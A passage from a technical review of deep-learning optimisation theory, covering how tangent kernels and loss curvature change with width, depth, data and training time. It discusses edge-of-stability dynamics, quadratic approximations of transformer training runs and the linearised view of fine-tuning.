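The table compares two training sets for a network of width 100,000 and depth 100 (a depth-to-width ratio of 0.001), with $\nu=4$.

| Examples $n$ | $Ln/m$ | Relative variance $V$ | Smallest eigenvalue before training | Largest eigenvalue before training |
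|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.55 | 0.0000015 | 30 |

If width goes to infinity first, $V$ and all the eigenvalues are 1. This is a fair approximation with 100 examples but a poor one with 10,000, so a small depth-to-width ratio is not enough to justify the infinite-width answer when the dataset is large.

This effect does not require a deep network. With one hidden layer and as many examples as hidden units, Hanin and Zlokapa's formula for fixed depth gives $V=2$ when $\nu=4$. If depth, width and data all grow in proportion, $V$ equals $\nu$ whatever the proportions are.

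Hanin and Zlokapa let all the quantities grow at once. Li and colleagues first fix the number of examples and let depth and width grow in proportion, then let the number of examples grow while keeping $Ln/m$ constant. Hanin and Zlokapa's result describes a posterior, and Li and colleagues' result describes a network at initialisation. Neither describes how a network changes during gradient descent, so they do not show that $Ln/m$ controls the change in the tangent kernel or the Hessian during training.

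### Networks and kernels with more data

In experiments with gradient descent, the gap between networks and their initial kernels widens as datasets grow. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer to tell dogs from horses in small synthetic images. They compared it with the kernel of the same network at initialisation and with the infinite-width kernel. In all three cases, the test error fell roughly as a power of the dataset size $n$.

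| Model | Exponent | Reduction in error with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 4.1-fold |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 2.7-fold |
| Kernel of the network at initialisation | 0.185 | 2.3-fold |

Vyas and colleagues used the NTK scaling and learning rates at which the kernel models could also converge, so a wide enough network would have matched the infinite-width kernel. But the exponent was still about 0.28 with 16 times as many channels, and a learning rate ten times lower reduced it only to 0.262. When they fixed the dataset at 4,000 examples and kept widening the network, its test error first fell and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

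They also extracted the kernel after training on datasets of different sizes, and compared these kernels by fitting each one to 500 examples. The kernels kept improving as the original dataset grew from 1,000 to about a million images, so the kernel did not stop changing at any dataset size in this range.

To see when the kernel changes, they trained on 64,000 images and repeatedly extracted the kernel during the run. It stayed almost constant for the first 140 steps, about half a pass through the data. The kernel's test error then fell in a nearly straight line on a log-log plot until measurements ended at 32 passes.

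Earlier studies had concluded that the kernel changes quickly for a few passes and then slows down. Vyas and colleagues argue that those measurements are compatible with their own and look different only because of the scale of the axes. A straight line on logarithmic axes means that each doubling of training time reduces the error by the same fraction, so the change per step still gets smaller. A kernel measured late in training can therefore be accurate for the next thousand steps but inaccurate for a run ten times longer.

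The experiments used two-class tasks on small images and measured how well the kernels predicted labels, not the kernels' eigenvalues. They are good evidence that the kernel changes in such networks, but they do not show how much the sharpness changed. Vyas and colleagues also tested expansions that include higher-order terms fixed at initialisation, and these did not match the network either. Low-order corrections to the constant-kernel theory may therefore be insufficient at practical widths.

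### Scaling laws and feature learning

Scaling laws are empirical formulas for how a model's loss falls as its size, data and computing power increase. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) write in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks via Feature Learning Dynamics* that most theoretical work on these laws uses highly simplified, solvable models. They instead relate scaling to the limit of a residual network that learns features.

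In their account, making a network wider or deeper brings it closer to a fixed infinite network. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the gap after 30 passes through the data shrank roughly like $1/L+1/m$. Once the gap is small, a larger network can gain little, which would explain why returns to size diminish. Changing the infinite network itself requires something other than added width or depth, such as multiplying the residual branches by $\sqrt{T/L}$ with a larger constant $T$. In small networks, $T=2$ improved performance, but $T=32$ made training unstable.

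This explanation covers width and depth but not data. Yao and colleagues' theorem holds for a fixed number of steps, and each step uses one new example, so the number of examples is fixed too. They proved convergence only when width goes to infinity before depth, although their experiments suggest the order does not matter. The limiting equations also become more complicated as training continues, because each step adds a random process that depends on all the previous ones.

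### How the final Hessian depends on data and depth

Two papers from 2026 calculate the Hessian of deep linear networks near the end of training, when the errors are small and the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ nearly equals the Hessian. Both assume balanced layers, in which consecutive weight matrices have matching singular values and directions. Standard random initialization does not balance the layers, but weight decay and training at the edge of stability tend to.

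Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, consider inputs with equal variance in every direction and a loss averaged over the examples. For a network that fits its data exactly, they find

$$\text{sharpness}=L\,a^{1/L}\,b^{1-1/L},$$

where $a$ is the variance of the inputs and $b$ is the largest eigenvalue of $Y^\top Y/n$, with the targets as the rows of $Y$. In classification with one output per class, $b$ is the share of examples in the largest class. With $a=1$ and four layers, the sharpness is 0.71 for ten equally common classes and 2.38 if half the examples belong to one class. For the equally common classes, increasing the depth to ten raises the sharpness from 0.71 to 1.26.

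The formula depends on the labels, whereas the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ before training depends only on the inputs and the weights. Measuring $G$ at the start therefore cannot predict the final sharpness in these networks. A larger dataset doesn't change the formula's prediction as long as the input variance and class proportions stay the same.

This contradicts an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which sharpness increased with the size of the dataset. Singh and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the shape of the loss and the behaviour of the optimiser, which their formula leaves out. Another possible reason is that they assume at least as many examples as input dimensions. The best linear solution then converges as $n$ grows, whereas a large nonlinear network may have to keep moving further to fit every new example. Their formula also gives the highest sharpness when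 nearly all the examples belong to one class, which should make the data easy to learn, whereas Cohen and colleagues found lower peak sharpness on simpler data.

In experiments, the predicted effect of class shares held with standard random initialisation and, approximately, with a tanh nonlinearity. It did not hold when Singh and colleagues used the original images without first equalising the variance of the inputs. The formula is therefore a weak guide to real datasets, where the variance is usually concentrated in a few directions.

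Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, address a different question about the spectrum. The Hessians of trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, which earlier work attributed to uneven variance in the data. Deng and colleagues removed this cause by assuming equal variance in every input direction and a target map with $r$ equal singular values. If every layer then has $r$ nonzero singular values, all equal to $\mu$, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian form two groups:

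$$L\mu^{2(L-1)}\quad\text{and}\quad\mu^{2(L-1)}.$$

The eigenvalues in the first group are $L$ times larger because all the layers contribute curvature in those directions, while only one layer contributes in the others. In a simulation with three layers, 10 inputs, 16 outputs and $r=4$, the first group had 16 eigenvalues and the second had 72, and the ratio of their sizes was about 3. This ratio also tracked the depth in tanh networks with two to seven layers.

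The general formula of Singh and colleagues gives the same two values. For two singular values $s$ and $s'$ of a layer, the eigenvalue is $(s^{2L}-s'^{2L})/(s^2-s'^2)$, up to a factor of the input variance. This tends to $L\mu^{2(L-1)}$ as both singular values approach $\mu$, and equals $\mu^{2(L-1)}$ if one is $\mu$ and the other is zero.

The two papers differ in how much they emphasize the role of data. Singh and colleagues found that the sharpness reached an upper bound containing the factor $L$ when the data had equal variance, but was close to a lower bound without that factor on real datasets with uneven variance. Deng and colleagues prove that depth alone can produce a gap in the spectrum, though they accept that uneven data also matter. The size of the gap in a real network may depend just as much on the data as on depth.

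### Which joint limits have solutions

Researchers have solved several parts of the problem, usually by holding some of the quantities fixed or by removing the nonlinearity.

| Quantities that grow | Held fixed | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Depth and data | The whole training run for squared loss (Lee and colleagues) |
| Width and data | Depth | Convergence if width grows at least like $(n/\lambda)^3$, apart from logarithms (Huang and Yau) |
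| Width and depth, plain networks | Data and steps | The kernel's randomness at initialisation (Hanin and Nica) and one training step (Li) |
| Width and depth, residual networks | Data and steps | Training for any fixed number of steps (Zhang and Hayou; Chaintron and colleagues) |
| Width, depth and data | No training steps | The posterior of linear networks (Hanin and Zlokapa) and their hidden-layer spectrum at initialisation (Li and colleagues) |

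None of these results covers a nonlinear network trained by gradient descent while width, depth, data and the number of steps all grow. In 2025, Bordelon and Pehlevan studied how data, width and depth affect the training of deep linear networks from random initialisation, but linear networks lack the curvature changes that nonlinearity causes.

Theory is missing the case that matters most for large models, in which data and training time grow with the network. Li points out that training compute is roughly proportional to width squared times depth, batch size and the number of steps, and that most theory lets only width and depth grow because the full problem is too difficult. If a model sees each example only once, as in much language-model training, the number of examples equals the batch size times the number of steps, so data and training time cannot grow separately unless the batch size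 changes. Li proposes calculating the effect of a single gradient step as the number of examples grows and $Ln/m$ stays fixed, which would be a first test of whether this ratio also matters during training.

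## How far curvature moves in measured training runs

No theory covers a nonlinear network whose width, depth, data and training time all grow, but researchers can measure the curvature of real networks as they train. In these measurements, curvature changes quickly at first and later tends to follow the learning rate, so its initial value is a poor guide to the whole run. Near the end of a run with a decaying learning rate, a fixed quadratic can describe training well for up to a tenth of the run.

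### The kernel early in training

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) found that a network's tangent kernel changes quickly at the start of training and much more slowly afterwards. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports the same pattern in a vision transformer trained for 800 passes through its data. The kernel's distance from a reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 passes, and heat maps of the kernel looked the same from pass 219 onwards. The second result is weak evidence, because the kernel covered only ten training examples and a heat map hides small changes.

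In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) measured the trace of the kernel matrix (the sum of its eigenvalues) in small image classifiers. The trace grew until the test loss reached its minimum. After an early phase, each halving of the training loss added about the same amount to the trace at every width. Wider networks started with a larger trace, so their relative growth was smaller.

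More data had the opposite effect, leaving the initial trace unchanged but making it grow faster as the loss fell. This is consistent with the theory, but Nikolaou and colleagues varied width and data only one at a time. They also estimated the largest width at which their networks still learned features, which was less than a tenth of the width of a typical large language model. This does not imply that language models are in the kernel regime, because the estimate comes from small datasets and a standard parameterisation, and the curvature of much wider language models does change during training.

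### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues trained three network architectures on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent at a range of learning rates $\eta$ and tracked the sharpness. It typically rose to about $2/\eta$, a phase they call progressive sharpening, then hovered around that value for much of the remaining run. In this second phase, which they call the edge of stability, the loss went up on some steps but kept falling over longer periods.

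The final sharpness therefore depends on the learning rate. Sharpness levels off near 200 at $\eta=0.01$ and near 100 at $\eta=0.02$. Predicting the final value from a measurement taken before training requires knowing $\eta$.

A quadratic with a fixed Hessian can produce neither the rise in sharpness nor the hovering around $2/\eta$. Its sharpness is constant, and gradient descent diverges if that constant is above $2/\eta$.

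Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain both effects with the third derivatives of the loss. Let $S$ be the sharpness and $u$ the corresponding eigenvector, with length 1. Applying the third derivatives to $u$ twice gives the gradient of the sharpness, $\nabla S$. Under gradient flow, the sharpness changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\nabla S\cdot\nabla\mathcal L .$$

Damian and colleagues note that the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions for most of training, in the sense that their inner product is negative. Reducing the loss therefore raises the sharpness. Once $S$ passes $2/\eta$, the parameters start to oscillate along $u$. At a displacement $x$ in that direction, the gradient is approximately

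$$\nabla\mathcal L(\theta+xu)\approx\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)+xS\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\theta).$$

The term $xSu$ changes sign at every step of the oscillation, but $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$ does not. It pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness each time, and the push grows with the square of the oscillation. The sharpness stops rising when

$$x^2=\frac{-2\,\nabla S\cdot\nabla\mathcal L}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

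If the oscillation is smaller than this, the sharpness rises and the oscillation grows. If it is larger, the sharpness falls and the oscillation eventually dies down. For a quadratic loss, $\nabla S=0$, so there is no such feedback.

The $uv$ network with a target of 4 gives a numerical example of the recovery. Training starts at $u=3.2$ and $v=1.2$, where the output is 3.84. With $\eta=0.2$, the stability limit is a sharpness of 10. Gradient flow keeps $u^2-v^2$ at 8.8, so it reaches a solution with sharpness $\sqrt{8.8^2+64}=11.9$. On a quadratic with that curvature, gradient descent would multiply the error by $-1.38$ at every step and diverge.

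In the real network, each step of gradient descent also multiplies $u^2-v^2$ by $1-\eta^2r^2$, where $r$ is the error. The error grows from 0.16 to 1.9 in size over ten steps. By then $u^2-v^2$ has fallen to 6.0, and the solutions with that difference have a sharpness of 10.0, exactly at the limit. Both the error and the difference keep shrinking from there, and training settles at a solution with a sharpness of about 9.0. (This small network has no progressive sharpening near its solutions. In a large network, further progress on the loss would push the sharpness back up.)

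The kernel can keep changing while sharpness holds steady, since the largest eigenvalue can hover around one value while its eigenvector rotates. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) studied the kernel's eigenvectors at the edge of stability. Across several architectures, larger learning rates left the final kernel and its leading eigenvectors better aligned with the training targets.

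### Training a language model on its own approximation

Meterez and colleagues tested directly how long a local approximation can replace the real loss. They trained a transformer with 12 layers of width 1,024 and about 150 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They used Adam on 3 billion tokens of web text, with batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. The learning rate rose during the first 10% of the run, then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak.

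They saved the model after every 10% of the run. From each of these checkpoints they continued training for another 10%, but on one of two simplified losses:

- The linearised version replaces the network with its linear approximation at the checkpoint and keeps the cross-entropy loss.
- The quadratic version also replaces the cross-entropy with a quadratic, whose curvature is the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ at the checkpoint.

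Everything else stayed the same, including the state of the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule. The parameters trained on the approximation were then put into the real network to measure its loss. An approximation counted as valid as long as it predicted the fall in the loss since the checkpoint to within 10%. For example, if ordinary training lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.90, the parameters trained on the approximation must give a loss between 2.89 and 2.91.

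The table shows how long each approximation held, as a percentage of the whole run. The highest possible value is 10.

| Batch size | Approximation | From 10% | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearised | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linearised | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
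| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearised | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

From the halfway point, the linearised network stayed accurate for about 460 steps (30 million tokens at batch size 64, or 1% of the run), but the quadratic approximation became inaccurate almost immediately. From the 90% checkpoint, the quadratic approximation stayed accurate for about 3,800 steps.

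These results are evidence against a Hessian that stays fixed from initialisation. Meterez and colleagues did not expand the loss at initialisation, but when they expanded it 10% of the way through training, both approximations failed within 0.3% of the run. The results support the much weaker claim that curvature measured late in a run can be good enough for the next several percent of it.

The two approximations differ because the linearised version lets the cross-entropy weights $\ell_i''$ change during training, while the quadratic freezes them. At batch size 64, the linearised version stayed accurate nearly twice as long as the quadratic from the 70% checkpoint, so a good part of the quadratic's error there came from freezing the weights. Earlier in training, the linearised version also failed quickly, so the network's nonlinearity contributed to the error as well.

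### Why the late approximations last

The learning rate is also low late in the run. If the cosine curve starts right after the warm-up, the learning rate is 63% of its peak at the halfway point and 13% at the 90% checkpoint. The parameters therefore move much less per token near the end, so a fixed Hessian would stay accurate for more tokens even if the true Hessian changes quickly with distance.

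Meterez and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate after the warm-up, averaging the parameters over recent steps. The quadratic was much less stable and tracked the real loss very poorly. Learning-rate decay therefore probably explains much of why the late approximations worked. They suspect a connection with the edge of stability, because a model trained at a constant rate stays near that edge, where a fixed quadratic is close to diverging.

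A fixed quadratic is reasonable for forecasting the last tenth of a cosine schedule, but probably not for forecasting what would happen if training continued at the peak learning rate, even if the forecast starts from a late checkpoint.

Using the Gauss-Newton matrix also helped. Meterez and colleagues found that, after Adam's per-parameter rescaling, the full Hessian's negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as its positive ones at batch size 64 and larger at batch size 1,024. The corresponding eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one type of weight matrix. The researchers tentatively attribute this to units that are almost never active. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so it greatly magnifies the curvature of parameters whose gradients are nearly always zero.

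A quadratic built from the full Hessian falls to minus infinity along directions of negative curvature. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this throughout language-model training in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* After warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue was usually less than a tenth of the size of the largest positive one, but it still made the quadratic diverge at every learning rate. They call this state the edge of convexity.

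The divergence can be fast. In a direction with curvature $-a$, gradient descent multiplies the distance from the stationary point by $1+\eta a$ each step. If the sharpness is $2/\eta$ and $a$ is a tenth of that, the factor is 1.2, and the distance grows about 9,000-fold in 50 steps. If $a$ is a hundredth of the sharpness, the factor is 1.02, and the same growth takes about 460 steps. The real loss does not keep curving downwards, so the quadratic approximation fails while training continues normally.

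The success of the quadratic late in training is therefore a result about $G$. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that this matrix is useful. The team, which shares two members with that of Meterez and colleagues, trained transformers with up to 150 million parameters using the full Gauss-Newton matrix to choose the updates. This took 5.4 times fewer steps than strong existing optimisers needed. They conclude that higher-order terms in the loss may not be critical for the speed of convergence. But their method keeps updating its curvature estimate, so each estimate needs to be accurate only for a short time, and the result is little evidence of how long one measurement stays accurate.

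### The same eigenvalues, but not the same Hessian

Meterez and colleagues also estimated the spectra of $G$ and the Hessian after 10%, 50% and 100% of training. They multiplied each matrix by 1,200 successive vectors, enough to estimate eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest. The spectra changed little between the halfway point and the end.

This is consistent with the table, where the quadratic from the halfway point failed almost immediately at batch sizes 1 and 64, because two matrices can have the same eigenvalues and different eigenvectors. For example, the diagonal matrices diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3) have the same eigenvalues, but the steep direction of one is the shallow direction of the other. A quadratic can also fail while the Hessian's spectrum stays the same if the learning rate is slightly too large for it.

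On a plot that covers six orders of magnitude, a doubling of the largest eigenvalue looks small, but it halves the largest stable learning rate. Meterez and colleagues did see signs of progressive sharpening as the learning rate decayed.

Noisy quadratic models may need only a stable spectrum. Li and Maddison's forecasting model assumes a fixed list of curvatures that decline as a power law. In the part of the tail that Meterez and colleagues could measure, the $i$-th eigenvalue declined roughly as $i^{-0.96}$ for $G$ and $i^{-0.65}$ for the Hessian. The shape of the tail was the same at all three batch sizes, with and without Adam's rescaling. These results support a power law with a constant exponent, but they don't support the assumption that the Hessian's directions are constant.

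### Noise and the stability limit

Real training uses small random batches, which lower the largest stable learning rate. Suppose that a model has one parameter, and that one example in 100 has curvature 100 while the others have none. The average curvature is 1, so gradient descent on the full dataset is stable up to $\eta=2$. With random batches of size $B$, the average squared error stays bounded only if

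$$\eta<\frac{2}{1+99/B}.$$

| Batch size $B$ | Largest stable $\eta$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.82 |
| Full dataset | 2 |

For small batches, the stability limit on the learning rate $\eta$ grows almost in proportion to the batch size $B$, so stability depends on the ratio $\eta/B$. For large batches, the limit approaches $2/\text{sharpness}$, and increasing $B$ further barely raises it.

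Meterez and colleagues looked for this pattern in their transformer. At each of three checkpoints, they fixed Adam's rescaling and trained on the quadratic for up to 10% of the original run. They multiplied the learning rate and batch size by factors between ¼ and 4 and ran each combination with ten random orderings of the data. The boundary between stable and unstable runs followed a constant ratio of learning rate to batch size at batch sizes 1 and 64, and a constant learning rate at 1,024. The learning rate used in training was mostly within a factor of two of the boundary, and halving that rate always made the quadratic stable.

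Cai and colleagues ran a similar test on more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. They estimated the most negative eigenvalue and added a penalty just large enough to cancel it. They then simulated up to 50 steps of training on the resulting quadratic at a range of learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation stayed bounded at the learning rate actually used but diverged at a slightly higher one. In one illustrated case, a learning rate 20% higher was enough to make it diverge. The method slightly underestimates the largest stable learning rate because the penalty also raises the sharpness. If the most negative eigenvalue is a tenth the size of the largest positive one, the sharpness rises by 10%.

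The two groups disagree about small batches. Cai and colleagues found that their smallest model was near the edge of stability for much of training at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024, but not at 256. Meterez and colleagues found that training was near a stability limit even at a batch size of 1, although the limit came from noise rather than sharpness. They argue that Cai and colleagues' simulations were too short to detect slow growth when each step covers few tokens.

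This objection is plausible. A simulation counted as exploding when the parameters had moved a distance of $10^5$. To reach that in 50 steps from a distance of 1, the distance must grow by 26% per step. Growth of 5% per step would also be unstable, but the distance would reach only about 11 in 50 steps. The longer test is therefore better evidence for small batches, though it covers only one model size.

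Cai and colleagues also found that training often leaves the edge of stability when the learning rate drops. It can return as the curvature grows if the drop was moderate, but after a large enough drop it did not return during the rest of the run. This fits the explanation for why the quadratic succeeded late in the cosine runs, when the learning rate had fallen well below its peak.

At a very large peak learning rate of 0.04, the estimated stability limit was on average only about a tenth of the learning rate in use. Training continued, but the final loss was worse. A network can therefore train at learning rates far above the limit given by its local quadratic approximation, but the approximation does not predict how well it will train there.

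### Larger models and longer runs

The four models of Cai and colleagues are among the closest measurements to a joint limit, because they differ in both depth and width.

| Parameters | Layers $L$ | Width $m$ | $L/m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 million | 4 | 768 | 0.005 |
| 104 million | 12 | 768 | 0.016 |
| 344 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.023 |
| 787 million | 36 | 1,280 | 0.028 |

Both the edge of stability and the edge of convexity appeared in all four models, whose depth-to-width ratio rises more than fivefold from the smallest to the largest. Cai and colleagues reported the same findings in an earlier workshop abstract, for models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

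These runs do not show whether a larger $L/m$ makes curvature change more. As with the μP networks of Noci and colleagues, models of different shapes can reach the same sharpness simply because they are at the edge of stability. A test of the theory would have to vary width, depth and tokens, separately and together, and compare how curvature changes before it reaches the stability limit, whereas Cai and colleagues designed their experiments to detect the limit itself.

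Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, followed curvature over a much longer run. They studied OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Measuring the sharpness directly takes a lot of computation at this size, so they used a substitute called critical sharpness. It equals $2/\eta_c$, where $\eta_c$ is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next update would raise the loss. Computing it usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives.

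For gradient descent on a quadratic, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the squared gradient along each eigenvector. If the eigenvalues are 20 and 1 and the squared gradient is split equally between their eigenvectors, the critical sharpness is 10.5. It equals the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, only if the gradient lies entirely in the sharpest direction.

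In OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell rapidly early in training. It then rose throughout the rest of the main 4-trillion-token run and a second stage of 50 billion tokens on more carefully selected text. The learning rate fell during both periods, which raised the stability limit. In smaller models, Kalra and colleagues could also measure sharpness itself, which fell during warm-up, stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose again when the learning rate decayed.

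This is the strongest evidence that curvature does not settle down in long training runs. OLMo-2 7B trained on about 570 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the experiment of Meterez and colleagues. However, critical sharpness can rise without any change in the Hessian if the updates turn towards directions that were already sharp. The two measures also moved differently in small networks trained on full batches, where Kalra and colleagues found that sharpness rose steadily from the start, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant at first and then jumped.

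A quadratic approximation can be locally accurate even while the curvature rises. If the sharpness doubles over half of a run at a steady exponential rate, it grows by about 15% over a tenth of the run. A forecast that holds the curvature fixed may still be accurate enough over the next tenth, but it would not be over the whole run.

### Fine-tuning

A fixed kernel is a more plausible assumption for fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a new task. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, usually takes fewer steps and often uses a low learning rate, much like the late part of a cosine schedule.

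Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, extended the tangent kernel to Adam and tested it on 14 language tasks. They phrased each task as filling in a missing word, which is close to what the model had already learned to do. A sentiment classifier, for example, can predict whether "great" or "terrible" completes a sentence about a film, so its outputs need to change less than if it had to learn a new output layer. With tasks phrased this way, training often behaved as a fixed kernel predicts.

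The behaviour is not universal. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out that some of Malladi and colleagues' results do not fit a linearised model. They make fine-tuning closer to linear by adding the penalty $\tfrac\beta2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, where $\theta_0$ now denotes the pretrained parameters. Plenk and colleagues used the same penalty to keep a classifier's kernel nearly constant.

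For squared loss, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues bound the distance that the parameters move by a constant times

$$\frac{1-e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}.$$

Without the penalty, the corresponding factor is $t$, so at $t=10$ it is 10, compared with about 1 when $\beta=1$. The penalty therefore keeps the parameters in a region where the linear approximation is more accurate, however long training lasts. The guarantee for the outputs is weaker, because the bound on the gap between the real and the linearised model still grows roughly in proportion to $t$. A strong penalty can also prevent the model from learning the new task well.

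Some fine-tuning works best when the model leaves the basin it reached in pretraining. Kalra and colleagues continued training OLMo-2 7B for 1 billion tokens on mixtures of mathematics and its original training data. They treated the model as leaving the pretrained basin if a step of the chosen size would raise the loss on the original data. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was usually highest outside the basin, with a high learning rate and little original data, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was best preserved inside it. The best compromise was a mixture of about 60% original data, close to the 70% that the curvature measurements had suggested.

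A model could leave the basin while staying in the kernel regime, since a linearised model could also raise the loss on old data. But a high learning rate moves the parameters further, so a fixed kernel is less likely to stay accurate. The kernel description therefore fits fine-tuning best when the new task is close to what the model can already do, or when a penalty keeps the parameters near their starting values.
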